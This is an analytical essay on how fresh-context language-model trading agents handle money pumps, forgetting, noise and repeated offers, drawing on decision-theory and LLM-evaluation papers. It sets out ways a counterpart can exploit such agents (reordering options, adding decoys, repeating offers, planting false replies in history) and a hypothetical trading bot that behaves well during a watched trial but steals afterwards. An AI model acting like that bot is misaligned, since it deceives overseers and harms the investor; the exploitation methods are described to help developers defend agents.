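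This can go wrong in two ways, the first of which is a tie. Suppose an agent books a trip in two calls, one for the flight and one for the hotel, and Rome and Milan are equally good. Both prompts describe both plans, but the second doesn't mention which flight the agent booked. If each call breaks the tie at random, there is a 50% chance that the client flies to one city and has a hotel in the other. Instructing the agent to choose the first city in alphabetical order solves the problem, because both calls then choose the same city.

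The other is noise. If the model gets the plan wrong on one call in ten, an agent that has bought the 20% ticket and survived the draw will swap back one time in ten. In the illustration, this costs the agent $6.25 on average, a tenth of what the naive chooser loses.

Instructing the agent to always refuse this swap, instead of going through the derivation, would be wrong for a client who started with the 80% ticket, because that client would rather have the sure 3,000. The same offer might reach either kind of client, so the prompt would have to specify which case applies.

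### Should the earlier plan count?

Philosophers and economists have argued about separability since at least the 1980s. Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) derives the independence axiom from the idea that an agent should base its choices only on the consequences it can bring about. This derivation requires separability.

Mark Machina, in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), replies that this begs the question. He argues that someone who violates independence cares about risks as a whole, including the outcomes that didn't happen, so it makes no sense to ignore the risks they have already faced and then accuse them of inconsistency. He gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She has no favourite, but she would rather toss a coin than hand the treat to either child, because tossing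 is fair. After she tosses, the loser asks her to toss again, pointing out that she prefers a toss to giving the treat away. She refuses, because the loser has already had a fair chance.

The mother's answer depends on her remembering the toss. If she forgot it, she would toss again, and if she forgot every toss, neither child would ever get the treat. A fresh-context agent that prefers fair procedures would have the same problem unless the software gave it a record of the toss.

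In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen accepts that ignoring one's plans can lead to losses, and concludes that a rational agent shouldn't ignore them. A resolute chooser does better by its own standards than a sophisticated one, which has to pay to protect itself from its later choices. Gustafsson objects, as in the case of circular preferences, that at the second offer the agent would be acting against what it prefers at that point.

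A fourth view, time-slice rationality, denies that there is anything to explain. Brian Hedden's "Time-Slice Rationality" (2015) defends it. On this view, requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single moment, and your own past plans have no more authority over you than somebody else's would. If your choices on Monday and Tuesday together lose you money, they are like the choices of two people who each act reasonably but together make them both worse off, and you need not have been irrational on either day. This view closely fits a fresh-context agent, since each call is a separate decision with no access to the others, but the client still bears the combined loss.

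Machina and McClennen seem right that the money pump alone doesn't establish the axiom. An agent that can see its plan can avoid the loss by keeping to it, and showing that it shouldn't do so takes a further argument. But this doesn't settle what a trading agent should do after the draw. If the client now wants the sure 3,000, an agent that sticks to the plan overrides the client's present wishes for the sake of earlier ones. Clients may well disagree about which wishes the agent should follow, so a developer should ask them. Otherwise the agent's behavior will depend on an accident of memory design, since an agent that can see its plan may keep to it and one that can't will choose afresh.

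### A loss that no trading history would reveal

The schemes so far take two offers, but Gustafsson describes one in which the agent might make only one trade. He aims it at the preferences behind the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais put forward as an objection to the independence axiom. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. In Gustafsson's scheme, chance decides whether the agent gets the gamble or the 11% chance of one million, and in either case the agent will pay to swap it for the option it prefers. If the two cases are equally likely, the swaps leave the overall chance of each prize unchanged.

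The same thing works with the tickets used here. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of receiving the 80% ticket for 4,000, and otherwise receives the 25% ticket for 3,000. Whichever it gets, it pays 50 dollars to swap it for the alternative it prefers, which is the sure 3,000 in the first case and the 20% ticket for 4,000 in the second. Its overall chances are the same whether or not it swaps, 16% of winning 4,000 and 20% of winning 3,000, so swapping only loses it the 50 dollars.

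A record of past trades wouldn't help, because it would be empty. The agent would have to consider what it would have done with the other ticket, which separability forbids. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post that responds to Gustafsson, rejects separability for this sort of reason. According to the post, an agent also chooses for its counterparts in branches where chance turned out differently. The idea comes from "updateless" reasoning, in which the agent picks the best policy for the whole problem and sticks to it after learning the outcome.

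That claim is controversial for a single person, since the counterparts don't exist. But a company may run many copies of the same agent, and then the counterparts do exist. Suppose 1,000 copies trade for one company, of which 200 hold the 80% ticket and 800 hold the 25% ticket. Their tickets are worth 1,240,000 dollars on average both before any trades (200 × 3,200 + 800 × 750) and after every copy has swapped (200 × 3,000 + 800 × 800), but the company has paid 50,000 dollars in fees. Each copy made one trade that it preferred, and the loss would not show up in any copy's own history.

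Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, suggest treating such a family of copies as one agent that forgets. They also list other reasons why an AI agent might not know what it knew before. It may have to delete sensitive data. For example, a driving assistant that takes over in an emergency might not be allowed to store information about the human driver. Or the agent may have been run in a simulation first, with no memory of it carried over to the real world. Human forgetting is unpredictable and therefore hard to model, but a designer can specify exactly what an AI agent will forget and plan for it.

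### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known problem about planning to forget. A driver has to get home on a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads somewhere bad (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he misses both, he can stay at a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

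A fresh-context agent can easily face this situation. Suppose it is prompted on Monday to either sell the client's shares or hold them and, if it holds, receives the same prompt on Tuesday. Selling on Monday makes no profit, selling on Tuesday makes 4, and holding on both days makes 1. An agent with perfect recall would hold on Monday and sell on Tuesday, but the fresh-context agent follows the same rule on both days.

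If the rule is always to sell, the agent gets 0, and if it is always to hold, it gets 1. It does better by choosing at random. Let *p* be the probability of continuing, or in the trading version of holding. The agent gets 4 if it continues once and then exits, and 1 if it continues twice, so on average it gets

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when 4 − 6*p* = 0, that is, when *p* = 2/3, and the value is then 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

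Randomizing therefore earns the agent money here, although it lost the agent money when a partner kept repeating a bad offer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a lone agent with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomizing. A forgetful agent may. If a developer sets this agent's temperature to zero to make it predictable, the most it can get falls from 4/3 to 1. At temperature 1, the model's score for holding would have to exceed its score for selling by about 0.69 to give the right odds. Using ordinary software to make the random choice would be more reliable.

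### Changing the plan at the intersection

The study notes *paradox of the absentminded driver* reproduce a passage in which Piccione and Rubinstein observe that the driver can want to change his plan on the road, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect and his preferences are the same. Suppose he considers only plans without chance, and so decides to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would then be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing, so he wants to exit. But if he concludes that he would have exited at any earlier intersection, he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

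In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argue that the considerations at the two stages differ but there is no paradox. For example, under the best random plan (*p* = 2/3), over three trips the driver reaches the first intersection three times and the second twice on average. At any given intersection, he should therefore think it 60% likely to be the first. If he exits now, he gets 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average. If he continues now and otherwise follows the plan, he gets 2 on average if this is the first intersection and 1 if it is the second, so 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

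In their response to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox*, explain that their aim was to point out major problems in the usual way of modelling such decisions. One practical danger is easy to show. Suppose the driver keeps the 60% estimate but reasons that, since he can't tell the intersections apart, whatever he decides now he will also do at the other one. For a new probability *q*, he calculates

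0.6 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*q*)

which is highest at *q* = 1/3. The new plan appears to be worth 1.8, against 1.6 for the old one. In fact, a driver who continues with probability 1/3 gets 1 on average, so the recalculation has cost him a quarter of the value of his plan.

The mistake is to combine two ways of reasoning that don't fit together. Tewolde and colleagues describe two consistent combinations. In the first, the driver counts intersections, as in the 60% estimate, and assumes that his present choice affects only this intersection. In the second, he assumes that his choice applies wherever he faces the same situation, but he must then count trips instead of intersections. Every trip includes at least one intersection, so he learns nothing new by reaching one and gets the original formula back. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the decisions at the two intersections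 are correlated only because of the driver's imperfect memory.

It's safer if the agent doesn't have to do this reasoning. A developer who knows the problem can calculate the policy once and include it, for example as "hold with probability 2/3", in the fixed instructions that every call receives. The calculation is easy with two offers but can be very hard with many. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Efficient methods do exist for a lone agent with perfect recall.

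### When locally best choices miss the best plan

An agent might instead look for a policy by improving its reply to one prompt at a time, holding the others fixed, until no such change helps. The best policy always passes this test, since any improvement at a single prompt would also improve the whole policy. In the driver's problem, only the best policy passes, with a probability of 2/3, but in other problems a worse policy can pass too.

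Tewolde and colleagues give an example with two prompts, the first of which the agent may face twice. At the first, it goes left with probability *l*, goes right with probability *r*, and otherwise takes a third action. At the second, it takes one action with probability *x* and another with probability 1 − *x*. Its average payoff is

5*lrx* + *r*(1 − *x*)

Suppose the agent always goes right and never takes the *x* action, for a payoff of 1. If it changes only the first reply, its payoff is *r*, and if it changes only the second, its payoff is 1 − *x*. Neither can exceed 1. But if it changes both, going left or right with equal probability and always taking the *x* action, its payoff is 5/4.

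The travel agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose Rome is now clearly better than Milan, but the agent's policy is to book a flight to Milan and a hotel there. Changing only the flight or only the hotel would leave the client in one city with a hotel in the other. An agent that could revise both bookings together would choose Rome.

Whether that sort of revision is enough depends on what the agent forgets. An agent has *A-loss recall* if every loss of information comes from forgetting its own actions. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) reports an earlier result that, for an agent with A-loss recall, choices that are best when the agent makes them also form the best plan. This result covers the travel agent only if the agent can also reconsider the second booking when it makes the first. Forgetting its own action then does no harm, because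 an agent with a fixed policy can infer what it did. For example, if the policy is to book a flight to Rome, the agent can infer that its flight was to Rome.

If an agent sees a chance event and then forgets it, no policy lets the agent infer what happened. Čermák and colleagues construct a problem of this kind, in which a chance event comes first and the agent later can't tell which of two situations it came from. The best plan is worth just under 2.5. Another set of choices is worth only 2, even though each choice is best given what the agent can reasonably believe at the time.

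A developer who can't store everything should first keep what the agent learned from outside, such as the result of a draw or what a partner said. If the policy is fixed and contains no randomness, the agent can reconstruct its own actions from these records. With a language model, this works only to the extent that the model follows the policy. If it accepted a trade by accident, it would later wrongly infer that it had refused.

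### The value of recall

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the payoff an agent gets with perfect recall divided by the payoff it gets without it. The driver would get 4 if he could remember and gets at most 4/3 if he can't, so his value of recall is 3. The travel agent's is 1, because a fixed policy gets it the same payoff as perfect recall would.

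The value of recall measures only the gain from remembering what the agent once knew. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, a forgetful agent gets at most 2/3. If it remembered everything it had seen and done, it would get 3/2, so the value of recall is 3/2 divided by 2/3, or 2.25. If it also learned the result of a hidden chance event, it would get 2, but no memory system could provide this further gain because the agent never had that information.

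When a lone agent plays as well as it can, forgetting can lower its payoff for only two reasons. One is absentmindedness, which means the agent may face the same choice more than once without knowing it. In Berker and colleagues' worst case, an agent has to choose left a set number of times and then right the same number of times, and its memory is wiped after every move. With four moves, it can't do better than choosing at random, which succeeds one time in 16. The other reason is chance. If the agent sees one of ten equally likely codes and has to enter it twice, but has forgotten it by the second time, it succeeds one time in ten. The value of recall, which is how many times higher the agent's payoff would be with perfect memory, is 16 in the first case and 10 in the second.

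Berker and colleagues also prove upper limits that depend on the structure of the problem. For a problem without chance events, the limit is 1 divided by the highest probability with which the agent can reach the best outcome by randomizing its actions. The driver has to continue once and then exit, which he can do at most a quarter of the time, so the limit is 4. The actual figure is 3 because he still gets some payoff if he ends up at the motel.

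A ratio needs a meaningful zero, and trading profits may not have one. If every payoff in the driver's problem were 10 higher, he would still lose 8/3 by forgetting, but the value of recall would fall from 3 to about 1.24. For a trading agent, the difference in dollars is more useful than the ratio.

Memory can also make an agent worse off when someone else can predict how it will behave. Berker and colleagues imagine an investor, Alice, deciding whether to use a trading bot. The bot starts with a free trial, in which it would be caught if it stole. Afterwards it manages Alice's real money and could steal it. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it behaves well both times, since trying to steal would probably get it caught in the trial. Alice can therefore trust it, and both of them profit. If the bot remembers the trial, it will behave well at first and steal later. Alice foresees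 this and decides not to use the bot, so both are worse off.

For this to work, Alice has to know that the bot forgets. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, argue that AI agents could prove that they forget by running inside secure hardware that lets outsiders check which program is running. They apply the idea to selling information, where a buyer wants to inspect the goods before paying but has no reason to pay afterward. If the buyer's agent provably forgets what it saw whenever it declines to buy, the seller can safely show it everything. Without such proof, the seller has to assume that the agent kept a copy.

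## Giving each decision a fresh context

An agent that forgets everything between decisions can't chase its losses or fall into a rhythm of trading, because it doesn't know about its earlier trades. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that traded on blockchains with real money, some of which began to treat the passing of time as a reason to trade. One agent's reasoning included the phrase "last trade was 6 ticks ago" (a tick is one step of the system's clock), which the model wouldn't have known in a fresh context. The developers banned fixed rhythms and filtered the agents' memory.

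Other failures in the same system came from the prompt, not from memory. Some agents made no trades while the market moved because their prompt gave the 2.3% fee before the market data. Others read "allocate up to 33%" as a target instead of a limit. A fresh context doesn't fix these failures, since every call includes the same wording.

A trading partner can therefore still exploit any pattern built into the model's choices. It can also profit from noise in those choices, and it can repeat an offer as often as it likes to an agent that doesn't remember refusing it.

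### Six tests of a model's choices

Buchanan and Foster came close to testing fresh-context agents, because they sent every query in an isolated session. Each prompt described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (how widely the returns vary) and asked for a one-letter answer, A or B, at temperature 1. They read the probability of each answer directly for the seven open-weight models, and estimated it from 20 to 50 repeated answers for four of the five commercial models. They then scored all twelve models on six tests, where 1 is perfect.

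| Test | What a perfect score requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers only with an option on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to be chosen | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the preference passes through a tie | 1.000 for all |
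| Transitivity | Choices between three portfolios, two at a time, don't run in a circle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity. Buchanan and Foster's text gives that as the lowest score, but their table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857, so about one in seven of its scored triples were circular. Some of those may have arisen by chance from near-ties, since each pair got only 25 answers. Wording also mattered a little. Gemma 2's score fell from 0.986 to 0.890 when Buchanan and Foster rephrased the prompt in more neutral language.

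These scores describe the model's more probable answer, after averaging over both orders of the options. A working agent sees one order and gives one sampled answer, so its trades can form a circle even if its score is perfect. For example, an agent with no preference among three goods that accepts each free swap half the time would accept all three swaps, and end up with the good it started with, on one attempt in eight.

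### Exploiting the order and the menu

The low reflexivity scores are less alarming than they look because, as Buchanan and Foster point out, a model loses nothing by choosing either of two identical portfolios. They therefore tested when position changes a choice that matters. They showed the open-weight models the same pairs in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same menu position both times. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally good.

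Their estimates also allow a rough calculation of how large a fee a trading partner could hide by controlling the order of the options. For Qwen 3 14B, being listed first added about 1.38 to an option's score, and each extra percentage point of return added about 0.63, so being first was worth about 2.2 points of return. The partner could charge nearly that much in each direction of a swap between equally good portfolios, even at temperature zero. But 2.2 is only an average, because the position effect varies between menus. For Qwen 3 8B, even the direction of the effect depended on which sample of menus Buchanan and Foster used.

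A partner can also add a bad option to the menu. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both scored about 0.5 for independence of irrelevant alternatives. A single comparison gets that score if the bad option triples the odds of choosing one portfolio over the other, for example by turning a 50/50 choice into 75/25. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. If the two portfolios aren't close in value, the same one may stay ahead even after the odds change.

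PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation of a software package for analysing choices, reports cases where a model's choice changed with the options offered. In its test, GPT-4o-mini made five kinds of office decision at temperature zero. For one job applicant, the model chose a phone screen over putting the application on hold, but chose the hold when automatic rejection was also an option. Across the five tasks, between 74% and 92% of cases contained no contradiction. The model is old and small, the cases were invented, and consistent choices may still be bad.

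These patterns come from the model's decision rule, so fixing them requires changing either the rule or what the model sees. Software can rewrite each offer to contain only what the agent holds and what it would get, then ask the question in both orders and trade only if the model accepts both times. Alternatively, a developer can retrain the model. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly neutral towards risk, which raised its reflexivity score from 0.836 to 0.994 and left no measurable position bias. When they trained another copy to be more averse to risk, its reflexivity also improved, but its score for independence of irrelevant alternatives fell from 0.920 to 0.800 and 5 of its 120 scored triples showed circular preferences. A developer should therefore repeat all the tests after training.

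### What a one-letter answer leaves out

Agents in use today usually reason before they act, but a model limited to a one-letter answer can't reason first. Buchanan and Foster say they measure the preference a model has before it reasons, which they liken to a person's snap judgement. They leave open whether the model would keep that preference after reasoning.

They also tried a small version of the experiment with reasoning, on four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. The position effect became stronger in all four, and in one it changed direction. Reasoning also made the models more sensitive to return, so a stronger effect on the score doesn't necessarily mean giving up more return. But the effect was also stronger when the estimates were converted into return. For Gemma 2, the better position made up for about 2.9 points of return without reasoning and 8.2 points with it. These models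 are much weaker than the models companies now use as agents, so the result shows only that reasoning doesn't automatically remove the bias.

Reasoning also makes preferences harder to measure. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two open-weight models reason before answering a yes-or-no question, then measured the probability of each answer. In about 87% of cases the reasoning had already stated the answer, so the probabilities partly measured whether the final answer matched what the model had just written. The same agent might put 99.9% on "accept" after one run of reasoning and 99.9% on "refuse" after another. To find out how often it accepts an offer, a tester has to repeat the whole process from the start many times and count the acceptances.

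### A secret price that doesn't exist

Reasoning can also mislead a developer about what the agent has decided. A developer might tell an agent to choose its lowest acceptable price privately and stick to it, but the models Huang and colleagues tested couldn't privately pick a number and keep to it. Shkolnikov's experiments show what changes once the choice is written down.

Shkolnikov gave the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and answer only "DONE". The test software, not the model, wrote "DONE" into the conversation, so every run had the same text up to that point, and none could contain a choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov then asked the models which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten.

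In another version, the instructions stated that the secret choice was number 8. The models then put about 99.9% of their answer probability on 8. When Shkolnikov asked for the value attached to the chosen number, they gave the right one in all 160 cases. In a third version, the model picked an option at random and the software wrote the pick into the history, and later answers matched it about 99% of the time. The model therefore has no particular choice until one is written down, and it then follows that choice.

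The percentages may not hold for other models. They come from a preprint by an independent researcher, which tested two model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The task was also easy, since the models only had to report a choice, not keep to a written minimum price while a trading partner gave them good reasons to go below it.

Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. An agent that sees only the public conversation can't both keep a newly chosen secret and answer consistently with it. Suppose the conversation so far fits two secret words, and the next question has a different correct answer for each. The agent reads the same text in both cases, so its answers have the same probabilities, and it can't be sure of being right in both. In their experiments, ordinary models were consistent in 2% to 26% of games. When the software kept a private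 block of text, updating it each turn and putting it back into the prompt, the best model was consistent in every game of hangman.

The proof applies to secrets that the agent picks during the conversation, not to those that the developer puts in the fixed instructions, which the partner can't see. A fresh-context agent can therefore have a private minimum price, as long as the developer specifies it (for example, "never accept less than 500 dollars") instead of telling the model to come up with a figure.

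### Asking fifty times

Suppose an agent selling a used computer has to choose a secret minimum price between 400 and 600 dollars. At each call, it behaves as if it had just drawn a minimum at random from that range, though no minimum actually exists. If a partner offers 410 dollars, the agent accepts when the minimum is 410 or less, which happens 5% of the time.

If the agent refuses, the partner makes the offer again. The chance that at least one of *n* independent tries succeeds is

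1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of success on each try. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50, this is 92%. An agent that would sell for 410 dollars only one time in twenty therefore almost certainly sells for 410 dollars. A person would notice by the third or fourth call that the buyer was simply trying again.

To keep the chance of a sale at 410 dollars below 10%, the developer could allow only two tries. For the chance to stay below 5% over 50 tries, the agent would have to accept this offer no more than about once in a thousand times. Ordinary testing is unlikely to show that the rate is that low. PrefGraph repeated each question 20 times at temperature 0.7, found that only 8% to 12% of menus produced more than one answer, and concluded that most of the model's inconsistency was systematic rather than random. That is probably right for that model, but an answer with a probability of 1%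 has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 tries. A partner who can make the same offer 300 times has a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once.

Even clearly bad offers can succeed this way. When one portfolio was better on both counts, the average score gap in Buchanan and Foster's open-weight models was 6.1. At temperature 1, a model with exactly that gap would choose the worse portfolio about once in 450 tries.

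If the partner can guess which model the agent uses, it can test offers on its own copy and make the agent only the ones that worked best. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who delegate decisions to the same model, since opponents can profit from learning its biases. Its experiment used matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly pick heads or tails and one of them wins if the picks match. A player with a predictable bias loses money to an opponent who knows about it. The models varied their answers, but several still chose in ways an opponent could exploit, and showing them their earlier choices didn't solve the problem.

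### What noise is worth to a trading partner

A partner who can make many offers also has to choose a fee. A higher fee brings in more from each accepted offer, but the agent accepts less often. The useful measure is *extraction per offer*, the average amount the partner gains from the agent per offer made.

Suppose the agent has no real preference between A and B, and the partner asks for a fee *f* to swap one for the other. With logistic noise, the kind in the earlier formula for one-token choices, the agent accepts with probability 1 / (1 + exp(*f*/*t*)), where the scale *t* measures the noise in dollars. At a fee of *t*, it still accepts 27% of the time. Extraction per offer is the fee multiplied by this probability:

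*f* / (1 + exp(*f*/*t*))

Let *x* = *f*/*t*. Setting the derivative to zero gives (*x* − 1) exp(*x*) = 1, so *x* is about 1.278 and the best fee is 1.278*t*. The agent accepts it about 22% of the time, and the partner gains 0.278*t* per offer. If *t* is 10 dollars, the partner charges 12.78 dollars and gains about 2,780 dollars over a thousand offers. After every second acceptance, the agent has its original item back.

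A definite preference does not make an agent safer. Suppose the agent values A at 30 dollars more than B, and *t* is still 10 dollars. The partner offers B plus 17.22 dollars in exchange for A, so the agent would lose 12.78 dollars in value by accepting. Once the agent has accepted, the partner offers A back for 42.78 dollars, which would lose the agent another 12.78 dollars. The agent accepts each offer 22% of the time, so the partner still gains 2.78 dollars per offer on average, even though the agent's preferences are transitive throughout. The partner does need to know roughly how much the agent prefers A, and it must be able to repeat its offers cheaply.

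Buchanan and Foster's estimates give an idea of how large *t* might be. At temperature 1, *t* is 1 divided by the amount that a percentage point of return adds to the model's score. That makes *t* about 0.67 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and 6.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. On a 100,000-dollar portfolio held for a year, the partner would gain about 190 dollars per offer from Gemma 4 and 1,700 from Llama. These figures assume that the models answer immediately and treat a fee as a lower return, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting losses. In a one-token choice, *t* is proportional to temperature, so halving the temperature halves the partner's gain.

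### When voting helps and when it hurts

One common way to reduce noise is to ask the model several times and go with the majority. If each answer is wrong 30% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of nine is wrong only when at least five answers are. The chance of that is

∑ C(9, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 5 to 9

which is about 10%. In a fresh context the errors really are independent, because none of the nine calls can see the others.

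But voting makes the model's more probable answer even more likely, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the model has a cyclic preference and accepts each trade around a loop of three 70% of the time. If the partner makes each offer once and the agent acts on a single answer, it completes the loop with probability 0.7³, or 34%. If the agent instead takes the majority of nine answers, it accepts each trade 90% of the time and completes the loop with probability 73%, because random refusals interrupt it less often. The difference is smaller if the partner can repeat refused offers, since the agent then eventually completes the loop either way. But if each trade carries a one-dollar fee, voting still raises the agent's average loss from 70 to 90 cents per offer.

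Refusing is usually the safe choice for a trading agent, so the developer can require more than a majority. If all nine answers must be "accept", the agent accepts each trade in the loop only 4% of the time and completes the loop less than once in 10,000 attempts. However, the agent also turns down good trades under this rule. A trade that the model accepts 95% of the time passes a unanimous vote only 63% of the time.

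Another way to reduce noise is to discard unlikely answers before the software picks one. Under a common setting called top-p, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent that is 95% likely to refuse will always refuse. In Shkolnikov's tests, where models answered questions about an equipment log, sampling settings of this kind left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. Where it was possible, about one answer in five was false. If an agent reasons before deciding, top-p applies to each token of the reasoning, so it doesn't guarantee the final decision.

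The table compares these measures in two situations. In one, a partner makes a bad offer 50 times, and the agent has a 5% chance of accepting it each time. In the other, the partner makes each offer in the loop once.

| Measure | Chance that the bad offer ever succeeds | Average number of acceptances | Chance of completing the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new answer per offer | 92% | 2.5 | 34% |
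| Reuse the first answer | 5% | 2.5 | 34% |
| Allow two tries | 10% | 0.1 | 34% |
| Majority of nine | 0.2% | 0.002 | 73% |
| Unanimous vote of nine | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Below 0.01% |
| Top-p of 0.9, one-token answer | 0 | 0 | 34% |

### Fixing the answer or limiting the offers

A developer can make the model repeat its first answer by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. A more reliable method is to save the answer in ordinary software and return it whenever the same offer comes back. The agent still has a fresh context because the saved answer never reaches the model.

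Whether reusing the first answer helps depends on how much the agent loses by accepting once. If the agent is selling its only computer, the partner needs to succeed only once, and reusing the first answer cuts the chance of that from 92% to 5%. If the partner is collecting a one-dollar fee on each trade, the average loss stays the same, because the agent has a 5% chance of accepting all 50 offers and otherwise refuses them all. In the case of repeated fees, the developer also needs to limit the number of trades.

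A partner can also get around a saved answer by changing the offer slightly, for example to 410.01 dollars, or by rewording it. The software should therefore compare offers by item and price, and refuse anything no better for the client than an offer the agent has already refused. If it also requires each new offer to improve on the last by at least 10 dollars, each retry raises the price the partner pays if the agent accepts. The limits must apply across all copies of the agent, or the partner can take its offer to another copy.

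Asking the model again is reasonable after a technical fault such as a lost connection, but not because its answer was unclear. Suppose a model accepts 20% of the time, refuses 20% of the time, and otherwise asks why the fee is so high. If the software discards the questions and tries again until it gets a clear answer, the agent accepts half the time. Similarly, when PrefGraph's makers gave GPT-4o-mini serious content violations and a menu of only mild responses, the model sometimes named a severe response that wasn't on the menu. They interpret this as a limit the model wouldn't cross. A trading agent's software should treat any answer other than a clear acceptance as a refusal.

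None of these measures suits an agent that randomizes on purpose. The forgetful agent that had to sell on Tuesday and not on Monday did best by holding with probability 2/3, earning 4/3 on average. With a majority vote of nine, it would hold 86% of the time and earn about 1.23 on average. With a fixed seed, it would do the same thing on both days, so it would either sell too early or never sell, and would average only 2/3.

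## Keeping the full history and resetting between episodes

A buyer who repeats a low offer fifty times gets fifty independent chances if the agent starts with a fresh context for each offer. If the agent keeps the full history of the episode, its first refusal is in context when the second offer arrives. This makes it more likely to refuse again, because language models tend to repeat answers already in their context.

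### Seeing an earlier answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency by asking a model the same question twice. In the first call, Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The second call repeated the question and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". It also included advice, which supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100% but was written by the experimenters. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was replaced with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

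Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Most of the difference comes from cases with contradicting advice, where it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer but changed about 12% of hidden ones, a figure inferred from the averages. These changes reflect only sampling noise and small differences in wording.

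Gemma was not just copying whatever answer it saw. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task that Gemma always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and wrote the wrong answer into the model's first reply. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. Still, it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Anyone who can write false replies into an agent's trading history could exploit this.

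The effect persisted when the experimenters invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so it probably doesn't occur because text in the prompt outweighs what a model learned in training. In that test, the change rates were 33.2% for hidden answers and 17.2% for visible ones. The effect disappeared only when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed 31.3% of hidden answers and 33.2% of visible ones, and the difference was not significant.

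That last result suggests a simple change to an agent's history: the software could write "a previous trader accepted this swap" instead of showing the acceptance as the agent's own reply. The agent would keep the information and might lose its attachment to the earlier choice. The change needs testing with trades before anyone relies on it, and it could also make the agent less likely to stand by its good refusals.

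### Why a stable answer can cost more

Kumaran and colleagues also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities of its two possible answers. When the first answer was hidden and the advice blank, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly what the evidence justified. When the first answer was visible, Gemma had no new evidence, but it repeated that answer more often and its confidence was 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

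Suppose a partner offers the same pointless one-dollar swap 50 times, and an agent that starts each offer with a fresh context accepts 5% of the time. An agent that sees its history also has a 5% chance of accepting the first offer. After that, it accepts 1% of the time if it refused the last offer and 90% of the time if it accepted. Keeping the history lowers the chance of ever accepting from 92% to 42%, but raises the average number of acceptances from 2.5 to about 4.2, because one acceptance usually leads to more. The history therefore makes the agent safer against a partner that needs only one success, but increases its average losses to one that collects a fee each time.

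A visible answer does protect against pressure. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as this rule requires. Opposing advice with a stated accuracy of 50% is no more informative than a coin toss, yet Gemma followed it more than half the time whenever its initial confidence was below 77%. A trading partner could exploit this just by mentioning an analyst who disagrees.

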